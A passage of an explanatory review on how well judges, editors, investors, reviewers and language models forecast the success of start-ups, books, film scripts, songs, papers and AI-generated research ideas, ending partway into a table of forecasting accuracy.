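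Investors sometimes argue that the best ideas divide opinion. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson turned down Airbnb because he could not imagine air mattresses on living room floors replacing hotel rooms, while Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator, was enthusiastic. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2025) tested whether such cases are typical and found that start-ups did better when competition judges disagreed more about them, particularly if the idea was unusual.

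In the 2024 version, Gius studied 2,650 start-ups from 67 competitions. At least three judges scored each start-up independently, and Gius measured their disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores. Start-ups that divided the judges more later raised more money, had higher revenue and were more likely to end in a successful sale or stock market listing. This was also true among start-ups with the same average score.

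Gius argues that an idea everyone likes will soon attract competitors, so a business can keep an advantage only if many people doubt its idea. This would explain why disagreement was a good sign for start-ups but not for the rejected machine-learning papers that Wang studied or the biomedical grants that Barnett and colleagues studied. Other researchers can build on a paper without taking away its citations, whereas a competitor that copies a business takes its customers.

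If disagreement were instead a sign of risk, these start-ups should also have failed more often, but Gius found that they did not. However, Gius could match only 1,060 of them to one database of company outcomes and 742 to another. Companies that failed early are probably less likely to appear in either database, so the data may understate the failure rate.

Some of the disagreement also came from unclear applications. Scores moved closer together in later rounds, after start-ups had revised their materials in response to the judges' comments. Before treating disagreement as a good sign, an investor would need to check whether it came from a real dispute about the idea or from an unclear application. The judges disagreed most about business models and were more likely to agree about teams.

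Many early-stage funds let a single enthusiastic partner approve an investment even when other partners disagree, much like the golden ticket in grant review. This can make sense even if the enthusiastic partner is usually wrong, because an investor can lose only the amount invested but may gain many times that. Scott and colleagues quote figures from Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf showing that 55% of US start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 closed at a loss, while the most profitable 6% produced half of the total gross return.

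### Paying in stages

Investors can also limit their losses from a bad forecast by investing in stages. They give the company enough money to reach a first goal, such as a working prototype or some paying customers, and then decide whether to invest more. By then they have information that was not in the business plan, and they can stop before investing the rest.

Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a 10% chance of success. The investor's share will be worth $80 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor who pays the whole amount at once loses $2 million on average, since 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2.

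Now suppose the investor pays $1 million for a prototype first and adds the other $9 million only if it works. Of the start-ups that would eventually succeed, 80% pass this test, but so do 20% of those that would eventually fail. Out of 100 start-ups, 26 pass, made up of 8 future successes and 18 future failures. The chance of success after a pass is therefore 8 in 26, or 31%. The expected profit per start-up is:

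expected profit = 0.08 × 80 − 0.26 × 9 − 1 = $3.06 million

The investor rejects two good start-ups in every hundred but avoids paying $9 million each for 72 bad ones. The table shows the expected profit with the same test for different chances of success.

| Chance of success before the test | Pay everything at once | Pay in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$6.0 million | $0.1 million |
| 10% | −$2.0 million | $3.1 million |
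| 20% | $6.0 million | $8.9 million |

A good forecast is still valuable to an investor who pays in stages. If a judge can pick start-ups with a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the expected profit rises from $3.1 million to $8.9 million. But staging makes mistakes much cheaper. If the investor believes the chance is 20% but it is really 5%, paying everything up front loses $6 million on average, while paying in stages roughly breaks even.

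The benefit of staging depends on how well the test separates good start-ups from bad ones. In the 10% case, staging stops being profitable if more than about 58% of the bad start-ups pass. Staging also works poorly for projects that are slow to show results. If only 40% of the good start-ups could pass the test so early, the expected profit would fall from $3.1 million to $0.2 million.

A software company can test a rough version with customers within weeks, but a company developing a drug or a new battery may need expensive equipment before it can run its first test. Scott and colleagues argue that expert judgement is most valuable in fields where early testing is costly, because it can replace some of that testing.

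A funder also learns less from a first payment if the company's only goal is to attract more investors. In Jang and Kaplan's data, a strong team helped a company raise its first $1 million but did not make a large success more likely. A fund that invested more whenever a company had raised $1 million elsewhere would partly reward strong teams rather than likely successes. Sales to customers or a working prototype would be a more independent test.

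## Editors and film producers choosing from proposals and scripts

A publisher that buys a book from a proposal also pays in stages, but it learns much less along the way than an investor learns from a start-up's first sales. The author typically gets a quarter of the advance on signing, a quarter when the publisher accepts the manuscript, a quarter on publication and the rest a year later. The publisher can turn down a bad manuscript, but it has paid most of the advance by the time it learns whether readers want the book. A film studio that buys a story or a script is in a similar position, so both depend on how well they can predict a work's success from its description.

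### What an advance shows about expected sales

Some of the most detailed public evidence on how publishers forecast sales comes from a 2022 antitrust trial. The US government successfully sued to stop Penguin Random House, the country's largest book publisher, from buying Simon & Schuster, the third largest. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022) describes testimony from executives, editors, agents and authors about buying and selling books.

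An editor decides what to offer for a book by weighing its expected sales against the cost of producing and marketing it. Editors estimate sales largely from those of comparable books. The main part of the offer is the advance, an upfront payment against the author's royalties. Authors keep the advance even if their royalties never reach that amount. A book whose royalties exceed the advance has "earned out".

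A book earns out when its royalties cover the advance, so an advance corresponds to a rough number of copies sold. The standard hardcover royalty is 10% on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. For a book that sells only in hardcover, with royalties on a list price of $30, a $250,000 advance earns out at about 58,000 copies. But publishers start to profit on most books before they earn out, when royalties reach about 70% of the advance, or about 41,000 copies in this example.

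Witnesses gave very different figures for how often books earn out.

| Witness | Books | Share that earn out |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of the publisher Hachette | Hachette's books | About half |
| Ayesha Pande, literary agent | Books by her agency's authors | 20% |
| The government's economist | Books with advances of at least $250,000 | Less than 15% |
| Andrew Wylie, literary agent | Books he represents | 5% |

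These rates are a poor measure of how well publishers forecast. Wylie testified that his job is to get advances that authors don't earn out, so his low figure partly reflects good negotiating. Auctions also push advances up. In one auction for a single book, the highest bid rose from $300,000 to $1.5 million over seven rounds. Hachette's chief executive described a "kind of auction fever" in which editors raise their sales estimates because others want the book.

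Most books would sell fewer copies than even an accurate forecast of average sales, because a few books sell far more than the rest. Suppose a publisher expects ten books to sell an average of 20,000 copies. If nine sell 10,000 and one sells 110,000, the forecast is exactly right, but nine of the books fall short of it.

The court called publishers' sales estimates "reasonably reliable" because books with high advances tend to sell well. It gave no figure for the correlation, and high advances could go with high sales for reasons other than accurate forecasting. Publishers put more marketing behind the books they expect to sell, and the novelist Stephen King testified that a book will probably do fairly well when a big publisher really supports it. Some of the largest advances also go to authors whose earlier books sold well, so publishers may be relying more on the author's record than on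 the proposal.

Publishers predict the biggest hits less accurately. According to a Penguin Random House presentation, only 35 of every 100 books make a profit, and the top 4% of the profitable ones bring in 60% of the profits. Madeline McIntosh, who ran the company's US business, named *Gone Girl* and *Where the Crawdads Sing* among the books that sold far better than it expected.

All of this evidence comes from the industry, much of it from people with a stake in the case, and none of it from a controlled test. The figures mix books bought from proposals with books bought as full manuscripts, and they leave out books that every publisher turned down. Evidence on how well editors choose is generally thin, because publishers keep their sales estimates private and a proposal that no publisher buys usually leads to no sales to compare.

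### Votes for unproduced film scripts

Film scripts offer a better test, because film executives vote each year for their favourite unproduced ones in the Black List, which Franklin Leonard has run since 2005. In *Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production*, Luo, Macher and Wahlen compared listed scripts with similar unlisted ones. Listed scripts were substantially more likely to become released films. Among released films with similar investment, those from listed scripts also earned more at the box office. In *Does the Black List find talent or launch it?*, Follows puts the differences at about twice the chance of production and roughly 90% more revenue.

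Executives therefore seem to know more about scripts than *From Story Line to Box Office* suggests when it calls the choice "largely a guesswork". Prices also support this, since *Soft Information, Hard Shell* (Goetzmann, Pons-Sanz and Ravid, 2004) found that buyers paid more for scripts that became more successful films.

The box office result is the stronger evidence of forecasting skill. The voters work in the industry that decides which films to make, and Leonard says the list puts "a very bright spotlight" on a script, so being listed may help to get a film made. Audiences mostly buy tickets without knowing about the list. But a script that executives admire may also attract a better director or cast, and comparing films with similar investment would only partly correct for this. Some listed scripts also had obvious advantages. *The Social Network*, for example, was written by Aaron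 Sorkin, who was already a famous screenwriter, as Film Comment's *Bombast The Black List* points out.

Vote totals also depend on how many executives have read a script. A script with ten votes from 100 readers ranks above one with five votes from ten readers, although the second impressed a much larger share of its readers. Luo, Macher and Wahlen could not observe which executives had read each script. They found that less experienced writers were more likely to make the list and ranked higher on it, and they think this is because more voters had seen these writers' scripts. Even the top-ranked scripts by these writers were much less likely to reach cinemas than scripts by experienced writers.

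Follows counted 1,901 listed scripts from 2005 to 2025, of which 576 (30%) had become films. Of those films, 55% were above the median for both worldwide revenue and audience rating. Follows compares this with 25% for films in general, which is correct only if revenue and ratings are unrelated. If films that earn more also tend to get better ratings, the true figure is above 25% and the listed films' advantage is smaller.

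#### A storyline or a complete script

Black List voters judge complete scripts, but studios also buy films from a pitch, in which the writer describes the storyline and writes the script only after a sale. Luo (2011), in *When to Sell Your Idea*, models the value of a film idea as the sum of four parts:

value = writer's record + writer's private knowledge + quality of the idea + quality of the script

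The buyer knows the writer's record before they meet. In the model, a pitch reveals the second and third parts, but only a complete script reveals the fourth. A buyer who decides before the script is complete therefore loses more the more films differ because of the writing rather than the idea.

Luo tested the model on 1,638 original film ideas that writers sold in Hollywood between 1998 and 2003. Among released films by writers with at least two recent films from major studios, those sold as complete scripts earned at least 60% more at the US box office than those sold as pitches. In Luo's model, established writers complete a script before selling it when they privately think the idea is strong, and pitch their weaker ideas. The gap may therefore mean that writers can partly predict how well their own ideas will do. It doesn't show that reading the script made buyers better forecasters.

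Writers without a record had less choice between selling a pitch and selling a complete script. Those with no recent major film sold 59% of their ideas as complete scripts, compared with 37% for those with two such films. Luo argues that buyers don't think a pitch from an unknown writer is worth their time, so the writer has to finish the script or drop the idea. Buyers depend more on the writer's record when they have little written material to judge.

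### The same songs in parallel markets

A famous rejection may have been a reasonable forecast, though people often take it as proof of bad judgement. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) mentions that eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. If success depends partly on luck after release, the book might have failed in another run of history, and the publishers' forecast might have been reasonable. The paper also describes mistakes in the other direction, such as the $2.2 million that MCA Records spent on a debut album by the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in its first three months.

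Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this by running the same market several times. They invited 14,341 people to a website, now known as Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. All songs started with zero downloads in each world, so any difference in a song's success between worlds had to come from chance and from visitors influencing one another.

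Songs that visitors liked when they chose independently did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Seeing the counts also made success more unequal. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of earlier visitors. Almost half of the visitors listened to the most popular song, compared with about 20% in the first experiment. Success became even more unequal. A song's share of downloads also varied about 50% more between worlds, although this increase was just short of statistical significance.

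#### A ceiling on forecasts

These differences limit any forecast based on the work itself. A perfect judge of the songs would have to make the same forecast for every world, because the songs were the same, and so could not predict the differences between worlds. As with disagreement between reviewers, the limit is a square root:

highest possible r = √(correlation between the results in two parallel worlds)

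Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment, and the averages from the two experiments correlated at 0.93. If 0.93 is the reliability of an average over eight worlds, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for a single world. As a rough estimate, the highest possible correlation between forecasts and songs' ranks in one world is then √0.62, or about 0.79.

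That is far above the 0.19 estimated for NIH panels or the 0.13 for mentors reading summaries of ventures. If luck after release mattered no more for grants and start-ups than it did for these songs, it could not explain why those forecasts were so weak. But nobody knows the ceiling for real markets. Salganik and colleagues expect marketing, reviews and media attention to make social influence much stronger there, which would lower the ceiling. On the other hand, each song in the second experiment had only about 21 downloads per world, so some of the variation came from small numbers and would mostly disappear among millions of buyers.

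The estimate also applies only to ranks, not to the size of a success. The most appealing songs varied most in their share of downloads, so Salganik and Watts conclude that failure is easier to predict than success. A publisher that earns most of its profit from a few books needs to predict those successes.

A forecaster also has to know who the audience will be. Visitors to the second experiment came mainly from a website for teenagers, and "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds. When Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, the song finished fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. Across all the songs, average ranks in the two experiments correlated at only 0.52.

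### Journals, where reviewers see the results

Unlike reviewers of proposals, academic journal reviewers read finished papers, and they only have to judge whether a study is sound and whether other researchers will use it. If proposals were hard to judge only because they leave out information, journal reviewers should predict citations well.

The best-known evidence against editors' judgment comes from Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), who followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Clancy reports that the journals rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited. Editors rejected 12 of them without peer review.

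The three journals published only 62 of the 808 manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere. Had they picked those 62 at random, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14 of the most cited. The result is therefore consistent with the journals having no ability to spot the very best papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against such papers. An editor may also reject an excellent paper because it is outside the journal's subject. Among manuscripts rejected after review, those with better reviews later received more citations, though the relationship was weak.

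Decisions made without review may be especially unreliable. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* cites research in which several editors of one journal screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, mainly because they judged novelty and likely interest differently.

Reviewers look more accurate in studies with larger samples. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, found that reviewers' recommendations strongly predicted citations in data on about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Economists often post drafts before publication, so the researchers could also count citations to papers that the journals had rejected. More favorable reviews predicted more citations among those papers too, so the prestige of a top journal cannot explain the whole relationship. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also supports journals'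 decisions. Papers that one journal had rejected later received, on average, only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

In an earlier version of *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) found that papers by authors who had published a lot received more citations than equally well-reviewed papers by others, so an author's record helped predict citations even after accounting for the reviews. Card and DellaVigna also asked specialists how many citations matched pairs of papers should have, and found no sign that prolific authors' papers were cited more than they deserved. They concluded that reviewers and editors hold prolific authors to a higher standard, perhaps to support less established ones.

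Some reviewers don't try to predict citations. Clancy describes a study that found no significant link between reviews and citations for 167 articles published in the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s. Most of the reviewers' comments were general impressions, judgements of the argument or specific criticisms. Only about 20% of the positive comments and 6% of the negative ones were about the choice of topic, which probably affects citations a good deal. The sample included only accepted papers, so range restriction would also have weakened any link.

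### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the research question and the planned methods before anyone knows the results. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in principle to publish the paper whatever the study finds. This resembles grant review, except that the journal offers publication instead of money and reviewers check the finished paper against the plan.

Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review pairs of finished papers from psychology and neuroscience. Each pair contained one of 29 Registered Reports and one of 57 comparable papers that journals had accepted in the usual way. On average, the Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, according to The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021). Their advantage was largest for the rigour of the methods and analysis. The two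 groups did not clearly differ in novelty or creativity, so the result does not support the worry that journals accept only dull studies when they decide from a plan.

It is less clear that reviewing the plan made the papers better. Researchers who choose this format may be more careful, and reviewers who recognized the format may have scored the papers generously. The study also compared one format with another without testing whether the plans reviewers liked best led to the best papers, so it did not measure predictive validity.

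Reviewers' approval of a plan does not indicate that its hypothesis is right. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers. Selective publication probably explains much of the gap, since researchers and journals often leave studies that found nothing unpublished. Registered Reports could also test how well reviewers judge plans more cleanly than grants do, because an accepted study should be published even if it finds nothing. A journal could ask reviewers to predict each study's results and later citations, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

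## AI-generated research ideas judged before and after they are carried out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas written by a language model and by experts, before and after other researchers carried them out. The AI ideas scored higher as proposals. Once the projects were finished, the AI ideas' scores had fallen significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on every measure, and were slightly lower.

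### Scores for the proposals

The ideas came from an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics with the same template. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test experts could not tell the AI ideas from the human ones. Overall, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had written each proposal.

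The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was significant. A second set of AI ideas, which one of the researchers picked by hand from the agent's output, scored 5.34 overall.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed little with one another. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two equal groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% by chance. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

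### Scores for the finished projects

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out within the researcher's preferred topics. Experts had written 19 of these ideas and the AI agent 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of about 100 hours each and submitted their code and a short paper. Another 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the results.

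| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra loss for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and each of these differences is statistically significant. The AI ideas also had lower final scores, but that gap is not significant if each project counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

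Proposal scores also did little to predict which projects would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. With so few projects, a correlation would have to be above about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so these results are consistent with both no predictive validity and the modest correlation of about 0.19 estimated for NIH panels.

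### Why the AI ideas lost more

One explanation is that the AI ideas seemed better in proposals than they proved in practice. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will succeed, and many assumed it would. One wrote that, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", an AI idea would make a solid paper. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Human ideas faced the same scrutiny but kept their effectiveness scores, so the human writers probably had a better sense of what would work. All the proposals were written in the same style, so the AI ideas probably appealed to reviewers mostly because of the results they expected, not because of polished wording.

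Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of why the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores. The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, mostly to datasets, models and prompts. The most serious change was to six AI ideas, for which researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these proposals had excited reviewers because native speakers of several languages would judge the results, and a later reviewer criticized the finished project for having no such judges. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the difference between the AI and human ideas' drops in score was slightly larger.

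The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. This could have hurt the AI ideas' results, although reviewers gave both groups the same average mark for code quality. Reviewers may also judge a paper more strictly than a proposal, which would explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. But stricter standards should lower both groups' scores, so they don't obviously explain why the AI ideas lost more.

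### Why the top-scored proposal disappoints

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose each proposal's score is its true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The proposal with the highest score is probably better than average, but its error is probably also positive. Someone who treats the score as the proposal's true quality will therefore usually be disappointed, even if the reviewers are unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

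If quality and error both follow a normal curve, and R is the reliability of the scores, then:

expected quality = average + R × (score − average)

The rest of the score's lead over the average, (1 − R) × (score − average), is luck. For the highest-scored of n proposals, this gives:

expected overrating = (1 − R) × (standard deviation of scores) × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

The expected maximum rises with the number of candidates, n, so a larger pool makes the winner more overrated. The table uses R = 0.2, the reliability that Forscher and colleagues found for three reviewers of good NIH proposals. All figures are in standard deviations of the scores.

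| Number of proposals | Top score, above average | Expected quality of that proposal, above average | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 2.59 |

Auctions show the same pattern, because the bidder who most overestimates an object tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* cites classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

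#### Whether random assignment rules it out

The AI ideas had gone through much more selection than the human ones. The agent produced 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked them to find the best. Each human writer submitted one idea. Random assignment came after this selection and could not undo it.

However, the model selected the ideas, while human reviewers gave the scores that fell. Selecting ideas the model had overrated would inflate the reviewers' scores only if the reviewers tended to overrate the same ideas. Si and colleagues found that the model's ranking agreed with the reviewers' scores 53% of the time, barely above chance, so the selection probably inflated the reviewers' scores very little.

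Random assignment kept researchers from choosing the ideas that looked best, but in such small groups the assigned ideas could still have had unusually high or low scores by chance. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average effectiveness score of 6.00 as proposals, compared with 5.48 for all the ideas the agent ranked highest and 5.57 for all those picked by hand. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If these differences were entirely due to reviewers' errors, new scores would tend to return to the averages of the full sets, lowering the AI ideas' scores and raising the human ones.

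The table gives a range for how much of the extra loss this could explain, because the result depends on which set of AI ideas is used for comparison.

| Measure | Extra loss for AI ideas | Part that regression to the mean could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.16 to 0.65 |

Even on this extreme assumption, at least half of the extra loss remains on every measure. Regression to the mean may therefore have exaggerated the result but is unlikely to have produced it. At the upper end of the range, the remaining extra loss in the overall score might no longer be statistically significant.

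### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024 and is far less capable than the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models, but three newer studies cover parts of it.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had AI systems carry out research ideas from 2025 models. One task was to improve a small language model's training in mathematics. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%. Newer models can therefore produce ideas that work, at least when many are tried. Whether an idea ran also depended on which model implemented it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas for this task to run, but OpenAI's GPT-5 got only 42% of them to run.

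*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is the closest test of whether an AI system can tell which of its own ideas are worth trying. Kanke gave six models from 2026 seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small experiments, five at a time. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results, finding 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The proposing models had ranked each set of five before seeing any results. Their first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the idea a model had written first worked about as well. The study had no human ideas for comparison and no human judges.

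Human reviewers in 2026 seem more sceptical of AI ideas than those in the earlier experiment. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers scored AI proposals and recent papers from 0 to 100 without knowing which was which. The proposals scored slightly lower than the papers for presentation (58 against 63) and much lower for expected success (50 against 71). In the earlier experiment, the AI ideas had scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness.

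This doesn't show that newer models have worse ideas. The papers came from researchers who had already done the work, so they set a harder standard than proposals written in a few hours. Several of the models were small and inexpensive. Reviewers also labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, and may have marked them down for it. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unclear whether the reviewers were right.

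### Whether good writing still signals a good project

Before AI could write proposals, persuasive wording seems to have told reviewers something about the project. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation from 2015 to 2022. These words made up about 1% of a typical proposal. An increase of one percentage point was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's record, the grant type and other factors. The result was similar in a smaller sample of applications to NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

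Proposals with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a measure of novelty. Funded projects whose proposals had 2% promotional words led to papers in journals with an average impact factor (roughly, citations per recent article) of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for those with 1%. The wording may therefore have helped reviewers recognize original work. But scientists who are good at promoting a proposal are probably also good at promoting a paper to a journal editor, and a journal's impact factor is a poor guide to how often other researchers will cite a particular paper.

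Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated how much of each grant abstract a language model had written or revised, using confidential applications from two large universities and all public NIH and NSF awards. They compared proposals by the same investigator so that differences in ability between scientists would not distort the result. The table compares proposals with high AI use (the 75th percentile) and low AI use (the 25th).

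| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Publications in the first year or two | About 5% more | No significant difference |
| Highly cited publications | No significant difference | Not a separate finding |
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |

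Distinctiveness measures how far an abstract is from the projects that the agency funded the year before. Rewriting old abstracts with AI hardly changed their distinctiveness, so the projects themselves, and not just their wording, had probably become more conventional. The funding advantage at NIH came with slightly more papers, so nothing here suggests that AI-assisted writing misled its panels into funding unproductive projects. But these are only correlations. For example, scientists may use AI more for routine projects, which would also explain why the extra papers were not highly cited.

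Well-written proposals probably predict success less well than they used to, though neither Peng nor Qian tested this directly. A clear and detailed proposal was once a sign that its writer had spent time on the problem and understood it to some extent, but a language model can now write one for almost any idea. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, proposals from Qwen3.8-27B scored 71 for presentation and 47 for expected success, while published papers scored 63 and 71.

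### Choosing among hundreds of AI-written plans

Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 200 AI-written plans should expect it to be better than average, but by much less than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates before acting on them, and the formula for expected quality makes this adjustment. If the plans average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.3, the top one will score about 8.6. With R = 0.2, its expected quality is 5 + 0.2 × 3.6, or about 5.7. A manager who compared the 8.6 with a single human plan's score would usually favour the AI plan too much.

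Adjusting every plan's score in the same way does not change the ranking. But vague plans are harder to judge, so their scores contain more error and they are more likely to rank at the top by luck. Reviewers should therefore adjust the scores of vague plans more, or ask for the missing details first.

Generating more proposals helps only a little. In the table above, increasing the number of proposals from 200 to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the selected proposal from 0.55 to 0.65 standard deviations. The real benefit would be smaller because models often repeat ideas. In the earlier experiment, about 95% of the agent's ideas were near-copies of others.

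Trying out a shortlist helps much more. Suppose again that there are 200 plans and R = 0.2, and that a trial reveals a plan's true quality exactly. The table shows the chosen plan's average quality, this time in standard deviations of true quality.

| Method | Expected quality of the chosen plan, above average |
|---|---|
| Take the highest-scored plan without a trial | 1.2 |
| Try 20 plans at random and take the best | 1.9 |
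| Try the 20 highest-scored plans and take the best | 2.5 |
| Try all 200 and take the best | 2.7 |

Even an unreliable score is useful for making a shortlist, since trying the top 20 ideas achieves most of what trying all 200 would. Whether a shortlist is necessary depends on the cost of a trial. In Kanke's study, proposing and running a small computer experiment cost $3 to $5 on average, less than paying an expert to read the proposal. The projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* cost about $2,700 each, because the researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus.

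Trial results contain errors too, so the plan with the best result will also be somewhat overrated. Claude's best idea, for example, reached 60.4% accuracy, the highest of 50 results on the same test problems. Its improvement would probably be slightly smaller on new problems, and testing only the winner again would take little work. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines this problem in randomized experiments and shows that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

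## The case for letting language models make the forecast

An AI agent can propose far more experiments than anyone can run, so quick forecasts of their results would be useful even if they were often wrong. Some researchers think language models could forecast better than people because a model can learn from thousands of past results. Grant reviewers rarely hear how a project ended, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

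Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning research, where an experiment often takes hours instead of years and ends in a score on a benchmark (a standard test). Researchers can therefore check hundreds of forecasts quickly. But a method that predicts benchmark scores may not predict the results of a five-year grant.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two research ideas would work better. A pair might be two ways to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, where the better one succeeds more often.

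Each pair of ideas came from a single paper at a leading AI conference, and both ideas had been tested under the same conditions. A language model extracted the results and summarized each idea without them. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one, and Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. In the last of four rounds of cross-checking, they found mistakes in 2.5% of the labels.

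Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training it further on 6,000 older pairs labeled with the correct answers. The finished system could also search for related papers published before June 2024. On 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after that date, it chose the better idea 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning models did little better.

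The 52% shows more skill than it seems to, because Wen and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Part of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement.

For comparison, 25 language processing researchers judged 45 of the pairs. Five researchers covered each topic, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, while the model was right on 29. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, would have raised the experts' total to 27. The experts hardly shared a view of which ideas would work, since they agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time and five people tossing coins would do so 69%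 of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas from an experiment by Si and colleagues, in which reviewers scored ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. They paired each new idea with the standard method it was meant to beat. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted which would do better in 21 of the 33 pairs. If most of the new ideas failed to beat the standard method, always picking the standard method would also have scored well.

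The table shows how much uncertainty these small samples leave.

| Forecaster and test | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
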